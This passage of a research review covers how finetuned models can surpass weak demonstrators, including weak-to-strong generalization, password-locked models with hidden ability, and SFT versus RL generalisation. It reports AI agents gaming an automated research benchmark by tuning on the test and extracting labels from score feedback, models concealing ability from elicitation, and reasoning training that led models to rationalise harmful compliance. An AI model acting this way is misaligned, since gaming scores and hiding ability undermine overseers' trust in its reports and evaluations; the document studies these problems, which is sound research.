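The proof also covers specialists. For example, four experts might each be perfect in a different one of four subjects and guess among ten possible answers in the other three. Each expert is then right on 32.5% of all questions. The student averages their answers, giving the right answer a probability of 0.325 and each wrong answer 0.075, so its most probable answer is always right. The student doesn't need to be told which expert to trust in each subject, because the expert who knows the subject always gives the right answer, while the others' guesses are spread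 evenly over all ten.

The same arithmetic can also make the student worse than every expert. If the three experts who don't know each subject share a misconception about it, the student assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.75. A student that always gives its most probable answer will then be wrong on every question, although each expert was right on a quarter of them.

### Chess players rated 1,000

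Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill fairly well. They trained small transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The training data included only the moves and result of each game, not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. For each model, they removed all games by players above a certain rating from the training data, then measured the model's rating in 300 games against a chess program.

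At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500, or slightly below. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should take roughly 95% of the points in a match. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat the players it had learned from.

Lowering the temperature seems to have helped mainly by preventing blunders. In positions from the first model's games, it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by over 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the chess program's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

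The effect disappeared for the model trained on players rated up to 1,500, which did no better than 1,500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 is not like one rated 2,000 who makes random mistakes. They found that moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits, which fits this explanation. But they could measure this only for common positions, mostly openings and endgames, so it doesn't show that lack of variety was the cause.

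If stronger players' remaining mistakes come mostly from things that nobody at their level understands, averaging should help less as demonstrators get better. A developer who hires excellent mathematicians to write proofs would then gain less from averaging than one who hires careless students, though the mathematicians' proofs would be better to begin with. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

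Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The chess result is an example of denoising, and the four experts are an example of selection. Generalization is the most interesting for a model already ahead of its demonstrators, because the model would have to combine what different people know to do something none of them could do. Abreu and colleagues study all three with simulated experts who each know part of an artificial collection of facts, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help. This controlled setting makes the causes easier to isolate, but it gives little evidence of how often generalization happens in ordinary finetuning.

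### Strong students with weak teachers

A model can surpass its demonstrators by averaging out their errors only if there are many demonstrators or the errors are random. But a strong student can still surpass a single weak teacher with systematic faults. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models smarter than themselves. No such models existed to test, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

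The experiment has three steps. The researchers finetune a small model on correct labels, which makes it the weak supervisor. They then have it label new examples, mistakes included, and finetune a large model on those labels. Finally, they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

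If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that just copies its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the model trained on correct labels gets 1. The PGR becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and that model is small. If they score 88% and 90%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

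Burns and colleagues tested base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The models had three kinds of task, which were answering yes-or-no questions converted from 22 language datasets, naming the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, as reward models do.

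| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | With larger students | What improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | A confidence loss, from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 when student and supervisor are close | Falls | Intermediate models between supervisor and student |
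| Predicting preferences | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Stays low | Extra training on the text of the answers, adding about 0.1 to 0.2 |

Student models beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, even though training pushed them to agree with the supervisor on everything. But the effect varied a lot in size and was smallest on the task closest to how developers train commercial models. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgements would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

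The confidence loss adds a second term to the ordinary loss. Suppose the weak label is "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The ordinary loss pushes the student towards "no", while the added term pushes it to stay confident in "yes". This works if the student's confident disagreements are mostly correct, as they seem to have been on most of the language datasets. The added term slightly hurt smaller students, and on some datasets it had little effect or made results worse.

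For chess, the researchers trained a slightly larger model on the weak labels, used its labels to train a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the weak labels, because students recovered more of the gap when they were closer in size to their supervisors. The same approach helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

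### How often students copied the mistakes

Burns and colleagues saw some students drift towards copying their supervisors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on preference prediction and about 15 on the language tasks. But the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against the correct labels, which a developer supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

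The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have copied at least 10 of its 30 mistakes.

However, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though larger models have more capacity to copy them. This is perhaps the paper's most encouraging result for training on weak demonstrations. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. The confidence loss reduced the copying further.

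Weak labels can also improve a student in ways its answers don't show. Evidence for this comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. On a subset of the language datasets, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the base model and 78% on a model first finetuned on weak labels alone. Full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on a flawed teacher's answers had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations.

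### Why a student might reject its teacher's errors

Theorists have tried to explain why a student model would fail to learn mistakes it is trained to reproduce. They mostly attribute this to the mistakes being hard for the student to represent.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude teacher that labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible", negative if they contain "horrible", and not at all otherwise. These rules would mislabel a review that complains of "an incredible waste of money". But many similar complaints use "horrible" instead, and the rules label those correctly. A student model trained on these labels that treats similar reviews alike can't reproduce the error without also mislabelling many of those complaints, so it gets the lowest loss by ignoring the bad label. Treating similar reviews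 alike also lets it label reviews that contain neither word.

Whether a student surpasses its teacher depends heavily on the student. A classifier that only counts words can reproduce the rules exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else. One built on a pretrained model's sentence representations improves on the rules. The argument also requires the teacher to be right more than half the time on each class, and wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours. The second condition fails when a teacher misunderstands a whole topic.

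Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the improvement for tasks where the answer is a quantity and error is the average squared difference:

$$\text{err}(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le \text{err}(\text{weak}, \text{truth}) - \text{err}(\text{student}, \text{weak})$$

The last term is the misfit, which is how far the student still is from the weak labels after training on them. The student's error is lower than the weak teacher's by at least this amount. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

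The proof is geometric. It treats the functions the student could learn as a region that contains the truth but not the weak teacher's function. Training finds the function in the region nearest the teacher's. If the region is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it, this nearest function is closer than the teacher's to every function in the region, including the truth. The region is convex when a developer trains only the last layer of a network, for example, but generally not when training changes the whole model. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with the loss that SFT uses.

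A student flexible enough to match the weak labels exactly has zero misfit, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement. Greater capability therefore helps only if the student becomes better at representing the truth without becoming equally good at representing the teacher's mistakes, and the theory does not guarantee that this will happen.

Newer work suggests that the student may not need to be stronger than the teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), both are linear models that can represent the same functions. The student sees too few of the teacher's labels to determine the teacher exactly, and this alone can keep it from copying every fault. When the student is larger than the teacher, both its size and the number of labels matter. If the same holds for language models, a developer with a weak demonstrator might do better with fewer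 examples, but a result about linear regression is far from enough to show this.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the effect occurs because finetuning elicits features the strong model already has from pretraining, which is close to what Burns and colleagues originally proposed. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the theories that preceded it are fairly abstract and typically don't guarantee that the effect appears under the kind of training developers use. Those theories are better at explaining why the effect can happen than at predicting whether it will happen in a new case.

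### Choosing which labels to trust

Since 2023, much of the work on weak supervision has tried to make students less dependent on bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the weak teacher's internal activations, which of the teacher's labels are correct, and finetunes the student only on the labels predicted to be correct. Each student can then teach the next, larger one. This resembles the chain that helped in chess, except that each step removes some of the errors.

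Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that with the plain method, the strong model often ended up worse than its weak supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had learned on. They instead trained the strong model with several weak supervisors at once and learned how much weight to give each. This method beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. Human supervisors would face the same difficulty, because developers most need a superhuman model for problems unlike those its supervisors have practised on.

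Taken further, the same idea lets a developer rely mostly on the strong model and do without human labels. One way is to look for answers that are consistent with each other. For example, if a model gives one of two replies a 90% chance of being better, it should give that reply the same chance when their order is swapped. A developer can check this without knowing which reply is better. They can search the model's activations for a signal that is confident and consistent in this way, then use it to label the training data.

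Such a search still needs outside information to determine which end of the signal means "better". It may also find the wrong signal, because a model's estimate of which reply most people would choose would pass the test just as easily as its estimate of which reply is better. The method may therefore run into the earlier problem of distinguishing the truth from what the demonstrator believes.

### Automating the research

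In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had found much better methods than people had. The weak teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including one that used the student's own judgements in place of labels. Their best PGR on a dataset of chat preferences was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000.

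Many of the agents' methods relied on information already in the student. One, with a PGR of 0.93, got much of its information this way. It searched the student's activations for the kind of consistent signal described above and used the weak labels to decide which end of the signal meant "better". It gave much less weight to training examples where the signal and the weak label disagreed. Later in training, it rewarded the student for being confident and giving the same judgement in both orders.

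The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. The agents could make unlimited submissions and see the score each time, so they were in effect tuning on the test. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both teacher and student. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected.

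Tests on other data better show how useful the methods are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, apparently because it depended on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker there. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within noise. They think they may not have drawn out the model's preferences well enough. Near-complete recovery has so far been shown only on a few datasets with two small models.

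### Restoring ability that a model is hiding

The weak-to-strong results above all involve short answers, such as a yes-or-no label or a chess move. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments on password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters are closer to how developers use demonstrations. The researchers knew how well each model could do with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability finetuning restored without it.

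On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem step by step, finetuning repeatedly on a single good demonstration from GPT-4 often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only a single letter and so provides little information. Putting examples in the prompt instead of finetuning on them did not restore the hidden performance.

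Demonstrations on one kind of problem also restored ability on others. In mathematics, 512 examples from one area, such as algebra, worked about as well as 512 drawn from all areas. Demonstrations in mathematics even helped restore programming ability, and programming demonstrations helped restore mathematical ability. The examples seem to have mostly taught the models to try properly.

Weak demonstrations recovered much less of the locked models' ability. The researchers took these from Llama 7B, an early Meta model that was worse at the tasks than the locked models were with their password. After training, the locked models were better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they were with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this matters for safety testing, because Anthropic had tried to bring out Claude 3's dangerous abilities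 by finetuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Such a test could miss much of what the newer model can do.

The model being trained also has to be able to imitate the demonstrator. On a task that involved explaining what was wrong with a program, training on high-quality demonstrations still left a large performance gap, probably because the models couldn't reproduce them well. Training on answers from a version of the same model that performed at full ability closed nearly all of the gap. This result favours demonstrations built from a model's own best work, if the developer can obtain it.

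The experiment probably makes recovery look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had trained the models to do well when given the password, so the hidden ability was ready to use. An ability that a model has never displayed may be harder to bring out. In a small test with models that had learned to hide their ability from the start of training, recovering it took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still not many.

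### From labels to demonstrations by people

A superhuman model finetuned on human demonstrations might not do as well as the students in these experiments. One reason is that demonstrations are much longer than yes-or-no labels. By the measure Vergara-Browne and colleagues used, a yes-or-no label gives an undecided student one bit of information, while a 1,000-token solution contains about 320 bits if the student gives each token a probability of 0.8. Most of that information concerns how the author writes and reasons, so the student has far more to copy. A student can also reject a wrong label, but it may copy a weak author's habit of skipping checks without getting any particular fact wrong.

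The Llama 7B result is the best available evidence on this point, and it is mixed. The students outperformed their demonstrator, as students trained on short labels did, but performed well below their own ability. They had just been trained to imitate another weak model, so students without that earlier training might have done better. Burns and colleagues list more complicated writing tasks among the extensions their method still needs.

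Pretraining may also have made the experiments too easy. The GPT-4 models were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, probably including questions much like those in the tests. The largest models often did about as well with five examples in a prompt as with finetuning, so the weak labels added little. A superhuman ability would not appear in human text, and a model might have acquired it through RL in a form that demonstrations don't easily bring out.

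Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer vision model that had been pretrained on unlabeled images. The newer model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so a student can surpass its supervisor even when its pretraining data doesn't contain the answers. This only partly settles the question, because sorting photographs is a familiar human skill, and the newer model may have already learned to group similar images on its own. In that case, it needed the labels only to learn what each group was called.

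Human demonstrators' errors may be the hardest part of the problem. Larger students resisted the mistakes of small models, which are often odd and hard to predict. People's mistakes may be easier to copy, because a capable model can predict people's beliefs well. It could predict, for example, that most mathematicians would find a certain flawed argument convincing. In Charikar and colleagues' formula, the misfit would then be close to zero, and so would the guaranteed improvement. Averaging over more mathematicians wouldn't help, since most of them would make the same mistake.

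The confidence loss might still help, provided the model confidently recognizes that the argument is flawed. In early experiments with different kinds of error, Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their supervisors by less when the errors were easy to imitate, but that the confidence loss could help even then. They also suggested checking whether the results are similar with human supervisors, for example by having third graders label data for the strongest models. A useful version of that test would use questions on which the children share a misconception and measure whether larger models copy it more or less often.

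## Whether demonstrations or rewards generalise better

Developers train a model on some tasks and hope it will also improve on others. RL did this better than SFT in an experiment from early 2025, which is a large part of why many people think that only RL generalises. Later work suggests that much of the difference came from which demonstrations researchers used and how long they trained on them.

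### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. For example, a jack, a 6 and two 4s make 24 as 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 under the training rule, but the new rule requires a different solution, such as (11 − 6) × 4 + 4.

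The other task was to follow a route through city streets. The model was trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The researchers also tested changes in appearance by training on black card suits and testing on red ones, or training on routes in New York and testing in other cities.

All the models began with some SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computing power.

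| Test (scores in %) | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, new values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, new directions, text (correct steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, new directions, images (correct steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, new suit colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

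RL raised every score, while SFT lowered every one. But RL added only three or four points in the card game with new values, so the model still failed about 85% of the time. RL also had to follow SFT, because the base model's answers to the card game rambled so much that RL alone produced no improvement.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. SFT again mostly failed under new rules. To find out why, they gave the finetuned models prompts with a new rule but marked the answers by the old one. In most cases the models scored about as well as they had in training, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new rule. They had never needed to read the rule in training, because every prompt had contained the same one.

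The researchers then varied the rule from one training example to the next, for instance by using random words for the four moves in Sokoban. This greatly improved performance under rules the models had not seen. For harder puzzles, such as those with a larger grid or a fifth card, the models also needed demonstrations with a chain of thought. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. SFT evidently passed on a general skill in this case, but the chains of thought came from a model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks.

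### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that others had trained to reason. Models trained with RL that improved at mathematics usually improved at other tasks too, while models trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base themselves on a single set of mathematics problems. For SFT, they used correct worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and for RL, they used only the problems' final answers. On four mathematics tests, the base model averaged 27.7%, the SFT model 49.8% and the RL model 53.8%. On four tests of other reasoning, including science and programming, the averages were 30.2%, 45.3% and about 51%. The SFT and RL models differed most on four tests of tasks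 that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, where the base model averaged 45.7%, the SFT model 21.1% and the RL model 53.2%.

Some of that last gap may be due to the form of the answers. In one of the four tests, the model must answer yes or no to whether a text contains made-up information, and the SFT model scored 2.3%. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the model probably often failed to answer in a form that could be scored. That is still a failure, but it doesn't mean the model had lost the ability to judge the texts.

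RL also improves generalisation when it follows SFT. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) applied RL to models already trained by SFT to reason about DNA, RNA and proteins. Scores rose fairly consistently on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem, with the largest gains on the unfamiliar ones.

### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some earlier experiments stopped SFT too soon. They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using 20,480 problems with long chains of thought that Qwen3-32B had written and that reached correct answers. After one pass through the data, their results were much the same as those of Huan and colleagues. Mathematics scores rose a lot, science and programming scores rose by a few points, and instruction-following scores fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

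They then trained for eight passes. Scores rose from 14.7% to 66.0% on the 2024 AIME, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond's science questions (the paper's appendix gives the starting score as 41.8%), and from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The training set contained no science or programming problems.

In science, programming and instruction following, the scores fell sharply before they rose. The table gives averages over three runs. One pass through the data takes 80 steps.

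| Training step | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Instruction following (%) | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

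The last column suggests why. After 20 steps, the model had learned to write long answers but not how to use the extra text. On one geometry problem, the model from step 40 kept writing that it was stuck, never switched to a simpler approach, and reached the token limit without an answer. The model from step 640 also made an arithmetic mistake there, but it solved the problem a second way, got a different result and found the error. A researcher who stopped after the first pass would have seen the long answers but little of the benefit.

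The dip and recovery also appeared when the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, used programming demonstrations instead of mathematics, or trained some other model families. Longer training helped only up to a point. Sixteen passes with the learning rate doubled and held constant made the model worse at nearly everything, including mathematics.

Repeating examples worked better than showing the model a larger number of different ones. With the number and size of updates fixed, training on 2,500 examples eight times each led to 61.7% on AIME, while training on 20,000 examples once each led to 48.0%. If SFT mainly taught the model to memorise, repetition would probably hurt its performance on new problems.

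Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game much like the one Chu and colleagues used, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The demonstrations included long chains of thought in which Qwen3-32B tried combinations, backtracked and checked its work. This training raised AIME accuracy to 41.7%, while training on real mathematics problems with the chains of thought removed raised it only to 17.0%. The model seems to have carried the habit of searching and checking over from a simple game to competition mathematics, rather than just memorising the demonstrations. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no long chains of thought, which may partly explain why their SFT models generalised so badly.

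### The same demonstrations for models of different sizes

Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the same mathematics demonstrations, with the same settings, to see what difference the model's ability makes.

| Model size (parameters) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 → 5.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
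| 4 billion | 11.0 → 30.7 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8 billion | 12.0 → 47.7 | 39.7 → 48.5 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| 14 billion | 14.7 → 66.0 | 44.1 → 63.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

On AIME, the gain grew with every increase in model size, from slightly below zero to 51 points. Only the largest model improved substantially on all four tests. The trend on GPQA is less regular, but the two smallest models started well below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the 4-billion-parameter model's large gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer.

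The smallest model seems to have copied the style of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached its length limit. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the largest and smallest models gave to the demonstrations. The largest model's advantage was mostly on words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the writer changes course or checks something. They examined only 11 demonstrations, but the pattern fits the scores.

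This is some of the best evidence that demonstrations become more useful as models improve, but it applies mainly to demanding demonstrations. When the researchers removed the chains of thought and kept the short solutions, the smallest model benefited too. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 22.0% to 35.6%, a bigger gain than the largest model's rise from 61.8% to 69.1%. Larger models also aren't always more capable. InternLM2.5-20B, an older model that was weaker to begin with, reached only 16.7% on AIME with the full demonstrations.

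The size comparison is also weak evidence about models that have overtaken their demonstrators, because the teacher, Qwen3-32B, was stronger than all four students. All the models tested were also far smaller than frontier models. The largest model Ren and colleagues trained had 27 billion parameters, and the other controlled comparisons in this section used smaller ones, while the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The trend might continue at that scale, or it might level off or reverse once the student has little left to learn from the teacher.

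### Solutions written by people

Ren and colleagues also trained on human-written solutions to the same mathematics problems. This lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's scores from 14.7% to 14.0% on AIME, from 37.5% to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 64.2% to 52.8% on instruction following. Training on Qwen3-32B's solutions raised all three scores, to 17.0%, 40.3% and 71.7%, even with the chains of thought removed.

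The experiment shows that finetuning on poor demonstrations can make a model worse at many tasks, but it can't show whether good human demonstrations would do the same. The human solutions were typically short and uneven in quality, and some had missing steps, whereas Qwen3-32B's solutions went step by step and had all passed a check for the correct answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores also fell more than the 14-billion-parameter model's on most tests, including AIME, programming and instruction following. If the models got worse because they were more capable than the people they learned from, we would expect the stronger model's scores to fall more.

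### A cost to safety

Training on long chains of thought also made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave models 300 such requests and measured the share of answers that a judge model rated as fully complying. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. After training on the same solutions without the chains of thought, it was only 23.3%. The demonstrations contained only mathematics, so the style of reasoning seems to have caused most of the change.

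The model's reasoning often justified complying, for example by concluding that an answer would serve educational purposes. A search for such phrases flagged 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after. When the training demonstrations had no chains of thought, it flagged 31.0%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and then treated its own reluctance as one of them. The phrase search is crude and can't establish the cause, but their explanation is plausible. If it is right, the same habit produced both the safety problem and the improvement in science.

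The base model had not had the safety training that developers give released models, so the exact figures may not apply to those models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found a similar problem in other reasoning models and reports that a small amount of training on safety reasoning largely fixed it. Ren and colleagues give no results on harmful requests for their RL models, so it is unclear whether training with rewards would have done less harm.

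### Giving both methods the same chance

Ren and colleagues compared SFT with RL on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates. The SFT model scored 66.0% on AIME, and the better of two RL runs scored 19.7%. SFT also led by about 12 points on GPQA-Diamond and 11 on LiveCodeBench, while results on general tests such as instruction following were mixed. They warn that this doesn't show SFT is better in general, because they did not match total computing power and because RL is sensitive to reward design.

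The caution seems justified, because Huan and colleagues used RL to raise the same base model's score to 55.7% on the same AIME problems, although they trained it on different problems. Ren's RL runs therefore probably fell far short of the best RL can do, and Huan's SFT run may have fallen far short for SFT too.

The two methods also received different information. In both studies, the SFT model learned from full solutions by a larger model, while the RL model had only the correct answers and its own attempts. Qwen3's developer had used RL to improve the model's reasoning. So these comparisons partly measure the value of a strong teacher, as does DeepSeek's, in which small models learned more from R1's outputs than from their own RL training.

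Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance. In their setup, RL generated eight attempts at each problem, while SFT used a single correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other areas. RL raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%, and SFT with one solution per problem scored lower than RL.

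The researchers then trained SFT on as many correct attempts as RL had used, about 39,000, which nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, so that the total matched as well, brought SFT level with RL. The incorrect attempts helped probably because many of them contained sound steps. Larger datasets also covered more of the rare methods of solving a problem, and the models used those methods more often on questions outside mathematics.

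SFT did best, and beat RL, when 90% of the demonstrations came from the RL-trained version of the same model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, so the best mix again came mostly from RL. The format of the answers may also have affected these results. When trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among up to ten options.

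*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces several low scores for SFT in published comparisons to two bugs in OpenRLHF, a widely used training library. With both bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL did better than newer methods that mix the two, at least in mathematics.

### When a better SFT score leads to a worse model

Since most developers use both methods, they also need to know which kind of SFT leads to the best model after RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then RL, and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. A model's score after SFT was often a poor guide to its final score. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in final scores.

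Some ways of raising the SFT score made the final model worse. Training Qwen3-4B for more passes over the same data raised its score before RL but lowered its score after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B improved fastest during SFT when it was trained on the shortest solutions, but it then gained much less from RL than a model trained on randomly selected solutions.

A model's average score can be a poor guide to how much RL will improve it. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, while a second solves each problem on 30% of its attempts. The first has the higher average, 50% against 30%, but RL can't improve it on the problems it never solves. The second will solve almost every problem within a few attempts, so RL can reinforce correct answers on far more problems.

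Kang and colleagues therefore measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in 64 attempts. When they compared SFT datasets, this measure predicted the models' final ranking much better than the ordinary score did. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, rose from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.98 for Mistral. When they instead varied the number of examples and training passes, the loss on demonstrations held out from training was also a good predictor.

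These results complicate the case for long training. Ren's models needed several passes before their skills carried over to other subjects, but Kang and colleagues found that eight passes gave a better SFT score than two and a visibly worse model after RL. The two studies used different data and mostly different models, so the best number of passes may differ between them. But a developer who judges SFT by its immediate results could easily train for too long. Chu and colleagues tested an extreme case, applying RL to a model that had been through far too much SFT on the card game, and it kept playing by the old rule.

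## Whether imitating another author's text damages a capable model

Finetuning can make a model worse at things it could already do, even on tasks unrelated to the demonstrations. In 2026, several research groups traced much of this loss to imitating another author's text, and found that it could happen even when that author was better at the task than the model. Others argue that the size of the training updates matters more than who wrote the text.

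### Chat answers that lowered mathematics scores

The researchers who ran the pirate experiment described in the first section also finetuned models on each other's ordinary chat answers. They had one model answer everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of chat prompts, and trained a second model, the student, on the answers. They then gave the student 200 problems from each of four tests. Students mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and on following instructions. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, some students did much worse, and they lost more on the harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

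The students answer each general knowledge question with a single letter, but they need a long chain of steps to solve an olympiad problem. So the training seems to have harmed their ability to reason at length more than their knowledge. The researchers tested four explanations for this.

Weaker teachers tended to do more damage, perhaps because students picked up from the chat answers roughly how capable their author was and lowered their own performance to match. But Qwen models also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were both stronger than they were. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicts no damage only when the teacher is about 13 percentage points better than the student. The trend also depends heavily on the Llama models, which were bad at mathematics and tended to damage their students. Without them, the correlation falls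 to 0.39.

Training on improbable text does not seem to explain much of the students' loss of ability. How much ability a student lost was only weakly related to how improbable its teacher's answers were to it. Students trained on lists of three-digit numbers written by another model also lost much less ability than those trained on chat answers, even though the lists were harder for them to predict.

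Training might also have damaged the student's parameters in a general way, as random noise would. To test this, the researchers trained the student on its own answers when the prompt contained label A and on the teacher's answers when it contained label B. Afterwards, the student did worse at mathematics only under label B, whereas general damage should have lowered its scores under both labels.

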